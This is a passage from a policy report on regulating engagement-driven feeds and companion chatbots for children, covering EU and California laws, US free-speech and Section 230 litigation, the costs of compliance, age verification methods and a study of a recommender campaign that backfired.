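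Article 40 of the DSA could help outsiders more. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from very large platforms to study these risks. The detailed rules list A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request, so a team could in principle ask for the launch log. Platforms can object on grounds of security or trade secrets, and researchers cannot use the article to make a platform run a new experiment.

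California's SB 1119 requires child safety audits of companion chatbots. The governor's office calls this the first such requirement in the United States, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). Under the text GovBuddy reproduces, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must complete an audit by the start of 2029 or before launch, whichever is later, and another every two years. They must also complete one before releasing a major change that their own risk assessment links to greater risk for children.

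The auditor reports on the company's policies, internal controls and tests of its safeguards. SB 1119 doesn't restrict engagement objectives, so a company could pass the audit with a chatbot it had selected because it produced long conversations, provided the company took reasonable measures against the fourteen listed behaviours. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including the makers of most specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

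The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state attorney general will receive a longer summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have given researchers anonymised audit data and required an annual public report. The final text omits both, so independent researchers will find it hard to compare companies or notice a weak auditor.

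The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that there were too few qualified AI auditors, that audits would expose sensitive information, and that "severe" emotional harm was too subjective a standard (CalChamber, 2026). The 2029 deadline allows time for more auditors to enter the market, and companies may protect sensitive information by making auditors work on the premises and restricting their notes. The objection about subjectivity is harder to answer, because two competent auditors could disagree about how a "reasonable child" would react to the same conversation.

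These duties also depend on knowing which users are children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. For chatbots used through a web browser, the age-checking standard will come from rules the attorney general is writing under California's 2024 social media law. Under the draft rules, a user's own declaration of age alone is not enough. The attorney general planned to complete the rules by the end of 2026.

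### Supervisors and penalties

The KIDS Act would divide supervision among existing authorities. Galissaire explains that Article 34 assigns social media, video platforms, gaming platforms and app stores to the DSA's supervisors, and assigns AI companions and general chatbots to the AI Act's supervisors. Data protection authorities would continue to supervise the use of personal data, and member states would choose authorities for games that are not platforms.

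Relying on existing regulators avoids creating a new agency but could split oversight of one product among several. Suppose a video app has an AI companion that discusses clips with teenagers, and the company uses those conversations to choose the next video. The DSA's supervisors would be responsible for the feed, the AI Act's for the companion, and a data protection authority for the personal data passing between them. Each might see only part of the engagement objective. Article 34 calls on the authorities to cooperate, but one of them would need to lead a joint investigation.

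Staffing also constrains enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit for the AI Act had 36 staff in July 2026. National authorities would share the work on chatbots, but the unit already has to evaluate powerful general models. In a July report for the Commission, outside experts recommended strengthening enforcement and evaluation capacity, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

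The maximum penalties are large:

| Rule | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Commission for very large platforms, national authorities for others | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Commission for widespread infringements, national authorities for others | 6% of worldwide annual turnover for Commission cases |
| California SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; families can sue for actual harm | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
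| California AB 1709 | The state | $50,000 per child |
| Better Feeds Model Bill (template) | State attorney general; users can sue | In users' lawsuits, $5,000 per user per violation or actual damages if higher, plus punitive damages for reckless or knowing violations |

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act as a regulation largely because it can enforce only rules that apply directly in every member state. When national authorities handle coordinated cases, each country's maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

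Under SB 1119, one negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million. Other laws in the same package expose large platforms to penalties of up to $1 million per child for negligently causing harm, TechSpot reports. AB 1709 lets the attorney general change which services count as covered platforms, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1709*. A company that moved its addictive features to a new kind of service might therefore avoid the law only briefly.

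High maximum fines deter little if companies expect not to be caught. With a 5% chance of detection, a fine of 6% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.3% of turnover. If hidden engagement optimisation raises revenue by 0.2% a year for three years, it brings in about 0.6%, twice the expected fine. In this example, raising the chance of detection above 10% would make evasion unprofitable without a larger fine.

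Enforcement of the DSA has so far produced little change in ranking objectives. Galissaire's September 2026 review lists preliminary findings against TikTok, Meta and four pornography platforms, and an open investigation of Snapchat. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge, inadequate advertising records and failing to give researchers access to public data. These violations did not concern ranking objectives, though the researcher-access finding could make outside checks easier.

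The Dutch lawsuit over Meta's feed without profiling achieved a more concrete change, since Meta now has to remember when users choose that feed. The court could check compliance by reopening the app and seeing whether the choice remained, without having to decide what the feed should optimise for.

### Why a substitute objective is harder to enforce

If a rule bans a system from using minutes watched, a regulator can prove a breach by finding one place where the system uses them. A duty to maximise long-term user value is harder to enforce because nobody knows the best value a feed could achieve. If the share of users who call their time well spent rises from 60% to 62%, the platform may have done its best or may have ignored a design that would have reached 75%.

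The model bill requires a company to maximise "one or more" metrics of long-term user value but lets it choose the metrics, so it could pick a survey question to which almost everyone answers yes. A ban on engagement optimisation avoids this problem, but the company can still look for a permitted signal that predicts minutes watched and optimise for that instead.

One solution is to judge the company against the alternatives it tested. Suppose it tries three versions of its feed:

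| Version | Change in share calling their time well spent | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 points | −1% |
| B | +1 point | +1% |
| C | No change | +3% |

A company with a duty to maximise the survey measure should ship version A, unless A causes some other harm. If the company ships C instead, the inspector has evidence of a breach and doesn't need to know the best feed anyone could build. The company could still avoid developing versions like A. A regulator could limit this by requiring the company to test some designs that outside researchers propose.

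### The case for judging outcomes

Regulators could instead judge a service by its effects on users rather than by its code. A company that replaced watch time with "interest match" as its objective would gain nothing if teenagers still used the app late into the night. Moehring and colleagues suggest measuring how many people use a service during school hours or at night, and asking users about regret, sleep and unwanted use. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already survey people about their online experiences, which requires no data from platforms.

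Surveys alone can't show what caused an outcome. An app popular with people who already sleep badly will have many tired users even if its feed is harmless, and exam season may keep teenagers awake whichever app they use. A holdout group solves this, but only if enough people answer the survey. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 completed surveys per group. If one person in twenty replies, the platform has to ask about 126,000 people per group.

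When results are uncertain, the outcome of a case may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a trial finds that a new feed adds two minutes of use after midnight, with an uncertainty range from a one-minute fall to a five-minute rise. The regulator would lose if it had to prove harm, and the company would lose if it had to prove safety. Albert and colleagues want the burden to fall on the company once there is some indication of an unfair practice. The experts' report for the Commission also recommends requiring providers to show that their services are safe for minors.

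No company can prove that its feed has no effect, so a rule that reverses the burden of proof should say how much harm the company must rule out. If the limit were three extra minutes of use after midnight, the feed in this trial would fail because the range extends to five minutes. A trial four times as large would halve the width of the range. If it found a one-minute increase, with a range from a half-minute decrease to a 2.5-minute increase, the feed would pass. This would give a company with a safe feed a reason to run a large holdout. When regulators must prove harm instead, a company benefits from running a test too small to detect it.

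## Free speech and other legal limits

A regulator may be able to enforce a restriction on engagement ranking and still lose in court because the restriction is unconstitutional. In the United States, companies rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over private speech. Their objection has three premises:

1. Ranking posts is editorial expression, like an editor's choice of front-page stories.
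2. A limit on what the ranking may aim for is a limit on that expression.
3. The state's interest in protecting users does not justify the limit.

The objection succeeds only if a court accepts all three claims. If it accepts the first two, the outcome depends on how strictly it examines the state's reasons for the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law, which regulates speech because of its topic or message. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive option would serve it, and few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

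### What Moody v. NetChoice decided

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had asked the courts to strike down both laws in full. The Court sent the cases back without a final decision because the lower courts had looked mainly at the biggest platforms' feeds rather than at everything the laws covered.

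The majority did explain how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's, saying that a platform makes expressive choices when it removes, labels or demotes posts under its own written standards. The justices relied on older cases. In 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and in 1995 it let parade organisers exclude a group whose message they didn't want to carry. The majority also rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of views on platforms, because the government may not decide what that balance should be.

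In a footnote, the majority left open the question of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion raised the same question about an algorithm that just shows each user what it predicts they will like. A feed ranked only by predicted watch time would fit this description. Most real feeds fit it less well, because their scores also include the company's own judgements, such as a penalty for clickbait.

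### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on SB 976

In 2024, NetChoice sued over SB 976, California's law requiring parental consent for personalised feeds. Federal district judge Edward Davila blocked two parts of the law, and NetChoice appealed to have more blocked. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). These rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders based on who seems likely to win.

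| Part of SB 976 | Position after September 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalised feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice couldn't sue for its members and had too little evidence to attack the whole rule |
| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked | Content-based, and California had less restrictive options |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | Content-neutral and narrow enough |
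| Age checks from 2027 | Undecided | California had not yet written the rules |
| Limits on notifications at certain hours | Blocked by Davila | California did not appeal |
| Annual reports on the number of child users | Blocked by Davila | California did not appeal |

The panel did not decide whether the companies' feed rankings are protected speech. Nelson wrote that the answer depends on how each algorithm works, and that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. NetChoice has over 100 members, but it named only six platforms that it thought the law covered and explained the workings of only three. To settle the question, the companies would have to take part in the case themselves.

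To have the feed rule struck down for everyone, NetChoice needed to show that the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. That would have meant surveying every covered service, perhaps including chess sites and Airbnb. Nelson conceded that current doctrine may make that unrealistic.

The ruling on like counts shows how easily a narrow rule can become content-based. California barred platforms from telling minors one particular fact about a post, how many likes or other reactions it had received. Following an earlier case, the panel held that the state could instead encourage voluntary filters or educate families, but it did not discuss how well voluntary filters work. Meta's figures suggest that they would do far less than a default, since very few users hid like counts when they had to opt in.

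The panel was more lenient about the private-account setting because it limits who can see a child's posts, whatever the posts say. The panel accepted as logical, without asking for experimental proof, that children would use a platform less if they couldn't seek the approval of a worldwide audience.

### Whether a personalised feed expresses anything

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, each explaining how its own feed works. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on 5 August 2026, Davila (2026) rejected their argument that ranking is editorial expression. Each company had told the court that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies choose to show whatever is interesting but let an algorithm work out what that is. A platform shows someone cat videos because that person has watched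 them before, not because its executives think cats are good, so Davila compared the feed to a mirror that shows people their own interests.

The companies replied that people make the important decisions, including the decision to maximise engagement. Davila held that setting this objective is not in itself an expressive message. This is the order's most important finding for a restriction on engagement objectives, because it treats the objective as a business decision, not an opinion.

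Davila's reasoning is less convincing where it separates personalisation from content moderation, which he accepts is expressive. The two are distinct when a platform first removes posts that break its rules and then ranks the rest. But a single ranking score can combine them by adding points for a predicted comment and subtracting points for low-quality news, and a neural network that estimates an item's value directly may not separate the two. Davila held that some content moderation in a feed doesn't make the whole feed expressive. A higher court could agree and still find that a particular company's score contains enough editorial judgement to deserve protection.

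The distinction also gives companies a legal reason to add quality terms to their ranking scores, because a platform that shows people whatever keeps them watching gets less protection than one that imposes its own standards. Users might benefit if those terms were large enough to change the order of posts. To determine whether they were, a court would need the kind of evidence that regulators need to check compliance.

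Chatbots are a different case because the company's model writes the words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old declined, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. That decision does not bind other courts. If another court held that chatbot output is speech, California's limits on what a companion chatbot may say to a child would be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a rule about how a company trains the chatbot, because the limits restrict particular statements, such as expressions of romantic interest.

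### Whether a limit on ranking limits speech

Even if ranking is expression, a state can argue that its rule does not restrict that expression. Under SB 976, a platform can still host or remove any post, and children can still search or follow accounts. The law restricts only the use of information about the child to choose what the platform shows next.

The companies' best precedent against this is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their sales pitches, and the Supreme Court struck the law down as a limit on speech. By analogy, a state that stops a platform from using a teenager's watch history limits what the platform can say to that teenager. Davila distinguished the cases on the ground that the drug companies already had something to say and used the data to say it more persuasively, while a personalised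 feed could contain anything. This distinction works only if feeds express nothing. If the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are expressive, *Sorrell* will be a serious obstacle to limits on the use of data.

Teenagers also have a First Amendment right to receive speech, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued to the Ninth Circuit in September with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) writes in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 stops young people from relying on tools that bring them other users' posts. Davila had already held that children can find the same posts by searching. The companies answered that search works poorly on services with so much material, and that teenagers can't search for subjects they have never heard of.

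That reply applies mainly to limits on data. A law that barred only optimising for engagement would still let a platform recommend unfamiliar posts to a 15-year-old, ranked by what the teenager had asked for or would call worthwhile. None of these rulings concerns a law that sets the objective directly, as the Better Feeds Model Bill would.

### Whether protecting children justifies the limit

Davila never weighed California's reasons for the law, since the state has to justify it as a limit on speech only if the feeds are expressive. If the Ninth Circuit finds that they are, the evidence of harm will become central.

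That evidence would probably be too weak to satisfy strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because studies had found a correlation between the games and aggression but had not shown that the games caused it. Research on ranked feeds has a similar gap. The best experiments recruited mostly adults, and none shows that engagement ranking damages teenagers' mental health.

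Intermediate scrutiny would give the state a much better chance, as the ruling on private accounts suggests. Courts have also become more receptive to laws that protect minors online. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors on social media. Masnick, a critic of such laws who writes for Techdirt, objects that the Sixth Circuit majority opened with selected horror stories and left out substantial evidence of a more complicated picture.

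### Pending challenges to the feed laws

Davila's order allows California to enforce SB 976's feed rules. Later in August he also refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown compliance would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies made the same request to the Ninth Circuit in September, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

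The same three companies sued over California's AB 1709 on 4 November, with Google filing in San Jose, Meta in San Francisco and TikTok in Los Angeles. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that supports the law, says the suits mostly repeat the arguments Davila rejected (*Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*). But the companies also argue that the state is making decisions that belong to parents. This argument is stronger against AB 1709 than against SB 976, which lets a parent consent to a personalised feed.

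In New York, NetChoice sued on 23 November to stop the SAFE for Kids Act rules, which take effect on 25 January 2027. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that adults will have to give up privacy to keep their personalised feeds. The rules require platforms to offer an age check that doesn't need government ID, and they restrict what companies may do with the information.

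The federal court in New York doesn't have to follow Davila or the Ninth Circuit. If it did, NetChoice might again lack standing to challenge the feed rule on its members' behalf. New York's limit on night-time notifications looks more vulnerable, because Davila blocked a similar limit in California.

### Forbidding engagement and requiring something better

A state can forbid optimising for engagement without regulating what posts say. If a law stops a platform from ranking videos for teenagers by predicted watch time, it treats a sermon, a prank and a campaign speech alike, and an inspector can check compliance without watching any of them. EPIC (2026) argues that engagement-maximising features are content-agnostic, so a ban on them doesn't single out any message.

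Enforcing a duty to rank by accuracy requires someone to decide which posts are true. A statement also does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about having won military medals. Enforcing a duty to promote deliberation requires someone to decide which disagreements matter and what counts as a fair hearing for each side. A law requiring platforms to favour posts that both parties' supporters like would, much like the Texas law in *Moody*, aim to change the mix of views people see.

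The table gives the scrutiny that each rule would probably face if the courts held that ranking is expression.

| Rule | What an official must judge | Likely scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking by watch time for under-18s | Which signals the platform uses | Intermediate |
| No ranking by watch time for political posts | Which posts are political | Strict |
| Rank by what users say they value | Whether the platform asks and follows them honestly | Probably intermediate |
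| Rank by accuracy | Which posts are true | Strict |
| Rank by approval across a divide | Which divide matters | Probably strict |

Stated preferences are the easiest substitute objective to defend because users rather than officials decide what is good. Companies could still object that a duty to follow those preferences replaces their editorial judgement with someone else's, so the third row is marked "probably".

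A ban on engagement ranking can be content-based too if it applies only to certain subjects. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a town's sign code because it had different rules for political signs and signs giving directions to events. A law that restricted engagement ranking only for politics or health would have the same defect. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking conflicted most clearly with users' stated preferences on political posts, but politics would be one of the hardest contexts for a US legislature to designate. The legislature could more safely define the context by the user's age.

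Courts also look at why legislators passed a law. If the record of debates is full of complaints about angry political posts, a judge may treat even a neutral rule as an attempt to restrict those posts. This is less likely if the complaints are about lost sleep.

The government can't easily avoid the problem by requiring platforms to publish information instead. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November over mental health warning labels, arguing that the state was forcing companies to deliver the state's message. A court has blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Davila blocked even SB 976's requirement that platforms report their number of child users each year. The model bill's duty to publish ranking weights and staff targets could face a similar challenge, though a duty to give them to a regulator in confidence might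 be easier to defend.

A government has more freedom when it is buying a product than when it is regulating one. The federal truth-seeking requirement for language models applies only to models sold to the government, not to chatbots sold to other customers. Platforms may choose to rank by accuracy or bridging without constitutional difficulty, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

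### Section 230 and the addictive-design trials

Companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. The Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether this protection extends to a platform's recommendations, and the appeals courts disagree. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. Relying on *Moody*, the judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and not just its users'. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of posts.

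The more companies describe their ranking as their own expression to gain First Amendment protection, the harder it is for them to claim Section 230 protection for merely passing on what users post. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that a company losing one protection should gain the other, but finds that Davila's order calls this trade-off into question. Companies could lose both without contradiction, because a feature such as an autoplay timer is neither a user's post nor the company's opinion.

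In the lawsuits over addictive design, families and states accuse companies of building harmful products, and companies reply that any harm came from users' posts. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal cases, held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims about endless feeds and addictive ranking algorithms. She held that it did not bar claims about poor parental controls or age checks, because a company could fix those without changing what it publishes.

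A Los Angeles jury later found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. In June 2026 Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Content and design are hard to separate in such a case, because people scroll through a feed to see the content in it. But a compulsory pause after thirty minutes would interrupt recipes as much as diet videos, so a jury can decide whether the lack of a pause did harm without judging any video.

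On 10 August 2026, with the trial due to begin that week, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in the states' federal case against the company (for California's account, see the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026)). The judges held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta therefore couldn't appeal before the trial, and the ruling left open whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

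The suits against AB 1709 also raise Section 230. That argument is stronger against the ban on personalised feeds than against the ban on autoplay, because choosing and ordering material is a large part of publishing.

### Rights and vagueness in the EU

In Europe, whether a feed is speech matters less, because a restriction on ranking also limits a company's freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A court therefore has to ask whether the restriction is proportionate either way. Article 11 protects the freedom to share and receive information, for users as well as platforms. Under Article 24, the child's best interests must be a primary consideration in every action relating to children. The Charter allows limits on most rights if a law sets them out, they leave the core of the right intact, and they are necessary for a legitimate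 aim.

The EU's Court of Justice gives legislatures considerable room to regulate business. In 2013 it upheld a rule that made broadcasters with exclusive rights to events such as football matches let rivals show short news extracts for little or no payment. The court reviews limits on expression more closely. In 2022 it upheld a copyright law that led platforms to filter uploads, but only because the law contained safeguards for lawful posts.

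Under this approach, switching autoplay off for minors is easy to defend because they can still watch every video. Barring 14-year-olds from having their own accounts is harder to defend because children have a right to information and to express their views, so their rights count both for and against the ban. The proposed KIDS Act's design duties would also affect adults whose age a service hasn't established.

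The KIDS Act can also be criticised as vague. Article 9's general ban depends on what counts as "compulsive or excessive use", and critics of such language ask how much use is excessive. Time spent may not settle the question, since a teenager who watches two hours of guitar lessons on a Saturday may be using an app better than one who watches forty minutes of pranks at 2 a.m. EU law requires rules to be clear enough for companies to foresee what they must do, and the need for clarity is greater when the fines are large.

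California's SB 976 avoids this problem because it defines an "addictive feed" by the data the feed uses, not by whether anyone becomes addicted. NetChoice argued that the term was too vague, but the Ninth Circuit panel disagreed because of that definition. The definition is clear, but it also covers many harmless feeds. The EU's wording is closer to the actual harm but harder to apply, although the examples named in Article 9, such as autoplay and streaks, settle the most common cases.

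Critics also argue that the phrase "addictive design" oversimplifies causation by implying that a feature acts on a child as a drug does. Loneliness or poor sleep may lead a teenager to scroll at night, and the same endless feed may not harm a classmate. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the four-week ChatGPT study is hard to explain for the same reason.

The law doesn't require a feature to be the only cause of harm, and EU courts let legislatures act before the science is complete. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved that it endangered people, but they said a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. For a feature such as autoplay, the best evidence would come from the company's own tests. If the company gave autoplay to a random half of its 14-year-old users, and that half watched 10% more after midnight than the other half,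 a regulator could show that the feature kept children up without deciding whether any of them was addicted.

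## What restrictions cost users and companies

If a restriction on engagement ranking makes people use a service less, the company loses advertising income. Some users will lose features they like, some will have to prove their age, and some may lose access to the service.

### Advertising income and time spent

A platform that lives on adverts earns roughly:

income = minutes × items per minute × ad load × income per advert

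Ad load is the number of adverts as a share of the posts and comments a user sees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, measured it with a browser extension that nearly 2,000 US Facebook users installed. Ad load averaged about 13%, or one in eight items. Suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day on the app, sees four items a minute and earns the company half a cent per advert. The user then sees 15 adverts a day, which earn the company 7.5 cents, or about $27 a year. If a new ranking cuts the user's time by 10%, the company loses about $2.70 a year.

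The company could try to recover the loss by showing more adverts. When the extension hid most adverts, people viewed 9% more posts and comments but spent hardly any more time on Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev calculates from this that a 10% rise in ad load would reduce time by only about 0.6%. On that estimate, the company in the example could recover its $2.70 by moving from one advert in eight items to one in seven, which would shift the burden to users. But Facebook would presumably have done this already if it were that easy. The estimate comes from an experiment that removed adverts rather than adding them, and advertisers may pay less for each advert when there are more.

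Rules that limit personal data can reduce income in a second way if they cover adverts as well as posts. In another group, the extension replaced each person's targeted adverts with ones aimed at other people. Clicks on adverts fell, and time on Facebook fell by 13% over 19 weeks. However, the effect on overall use of the platform is not statistically significant under a stricter test.

A separate experiment in the same work is more relevant to the dispute about harmful content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install an extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people spent some of the time they saved on sites where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't therefore loses some income to them, which is the same problem companion companies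 face.

The lost minutes may not have been worth much to users. In a companion survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev varied the toxicity of posts, recorded whether people clicked to see more, and used a paid transcription task as a proxy for welfare. The results suggest that toxic posts can hold attention while leaving people worse off, though the welfare findings were mixed. Where that happens, losing some of that engagement hurts the company but benefits users.

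How much use a platform loses depends on what it replaces engagement with. Facebook lost 0.18% of visits when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts, while the random feed in India cut time spent by 35%. Bridging rankings changed use by less than a minute a day in either direction.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much income companies would lose under the feed laws in California, New York or the EU. Laws that cover only minors limit the loss. When researchers switched Facebook users to a chronological feed, time spent on the platform fell by about 20%. If under-16s brought in 5% of a platform's income in a state and their time there fell by the same proportion, the platform would lose 1% of its income in that state. Meta has agreed to pay far more than that to end litigation. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for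 kids* (2026) reports that its August settlement with US states cost $18 billion and committed it to changes similar to those in California's AB 1709. Meta therefore considers such a redesign possible, at least when the alternative is a long court case.

Smaller companies may struggle more with the engineering work than with the lost income. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the Digital Fairness Act's 12-month deadline as short for a law that requires so many businesses to redesign their interfaces. A longer deadline for small firms would reduce this burden without weakening the rule for the largest platforms.

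### Excluding children instead of redesigning

A company can also comply by turning children away. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), raised this possibility when it asked California's governor to veto AB 1709. It argued that the bill would effectively ban under-16s from social media, because the bill's definition of an addictive feed covers nearly every system that recommends one user's posts to another. In the EFF's view, children could barely use the remaining service. Teenagers who post art or political opinions would lose their audience, and those who can't find acceptance where they live would lose a community.

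According to an EFF statement (2026), California's restrictions would bar platforms from using the list of accounts a child follows. If so, a 14-year-old who opened the app could not see friends' latest posts. New York's law avoids this by exempting accounts that the user has asked to see, and a similar exemption in California would remove much of the problem.

Supporters of AB 1709 reply that it bans features, not children. The bill began as an outright ban. In June, EPIC (2026) warned that companies would comply by removing children and keeping the features, as they were doing in Florida by deleting or suspending minors' accounts. After lawmakers rewrote the bill, EPIC (2026) praised it for preserving young people's access.

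EPIC is right that the final law lets companies keep serving children, but EFF may be right that some will stop. Common Sense Media, which co-sponsored the bill, accepts this possibility. It thinks companies must design their products to be safe for children or not offer them to children.

The size of the penalty affects that decision. Suppose a 14-year-old using a redesigned feed would bring a company $24 a year and the feed would cost $10 a year to run, so the company would gain $14 by keeping the child. AB 1709 allows penalties of up to $50,000 per child. If the company thought its chance of paying the maximum for an honest mistake was more than about one in 3,600 each year, it would expect to lose money. Lawmakers could make redesign more attractive by lowering the penalty for honest mistakes when a company offers children a compliant service.

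Attempts to exclude children often fail. Australia barred under-16s from having social media accounts in December 2025, and platforms closed 4.7 million accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Yet EPIC cites early data showing that seven in ten under-16s who had accounts before the ban still had them. Companies can also use autoplay and endless feeds on people without accounts and track them by device, so a restriction needs to cover those visitors too.

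### Age checks

To treat children differently, a platform has to identify which users are children, which means checking adults too. If 6% of users are under 16, a platform that checks everyone examines about 16 older users for each child. The main methods of checking age differ in what they require of users and in how they fail.

| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration to the platform | A birth date | Children can lie |
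| Signal from the device | A birth date, entered when someone sets up the phone | The date may be false, or a family may share the device |
| Estimate from the face | A photo or video | Unreliable near the age limit |
| Identity document | An official record of name and age | Some people have none, and children can borrow one |
| Inference from behaviour | Nothing new, but the platform analyses past activity | Little to go on for a new account |

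The best public figures on accuracy are for age estimates made from faces. In May 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the best result on a set of visa photos had an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were usually larger for women's faces. EFF also complains that accuracy differs by race and gender, but gives no figures.

An average error of about three years matters far more for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old. The table assumes that errors average 3.1 years, follow a normal distribution and are equally likely in either direction at every age. Newer software may be more accurate.

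| True age | Wrong if the pass mark is 16 | Wrong if the pass mark is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30% pass as old enough | 6% pass as old enough |
| 20 | 15% fail | 50% fail |
| 25 | 1% fail | 10% fail |

A higher pass mark catches more children but sends more young adults to a second check, which usually means showing a document. EFF points out that many people aged 16 and over have no government ID. It also warns that companies would stockpile identity documents and face scans, which would attract thieves.

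Platforms can avoid some of these checks. For example, an account opened 17 years ago almost certainly doesn't belong to a 15-year-old. An outside service can also check a document, tell the platform only that the person is over 16, and delete the copy. California's device-level age signals are due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Ungovr. They would spare people from giving their age separately to every app, but if someone entered a false birth date, every app would rely on it.

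Another option is to require no new age checks. The proposed Digital Fairness Act's limits on targeted adverts and prices for minors apply only when a business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor, and they don't require it to collect more data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this makes the bans narrower than they sound. This approach protects adults' privacy but leaves out children whose age the company doesn't know.

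As with classifiers for political posts, errors do less harm when the restriction is mild, so a less intrusive age check can be enough. A 20-year-old mistaken for a minor can manage without autoplay until an appeal succeeds, but may lose years of messages and photos if the account is removed.

### A campaign that kept people awake

Recommenders keep learning while a restriction is in force, so a measure meant to reduce use can increase it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that used videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. The platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the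 boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the data the recommender gained from the campaign. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on their interest in them. The campaign showed these users celebrities and recorded their interest. When it ended, the recommender used the new data to show them more celebrity videos, which kept them watching.

The campaign's result is a reason for caution about inserting health messages and breaks into a feed that still learns from viewing. Suppose a law requires a pause after 30 minutes and the platform fills it with a cheerful film about sleep. A teenager who watches to the end may get more films with the same presenter at midnight. A blank screen with a clock would give the recommender less to learn from. The result isn't evidence that restricting an engagement objective would backfire, because the campaign promoted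 particular videos without changing the platform's objective.

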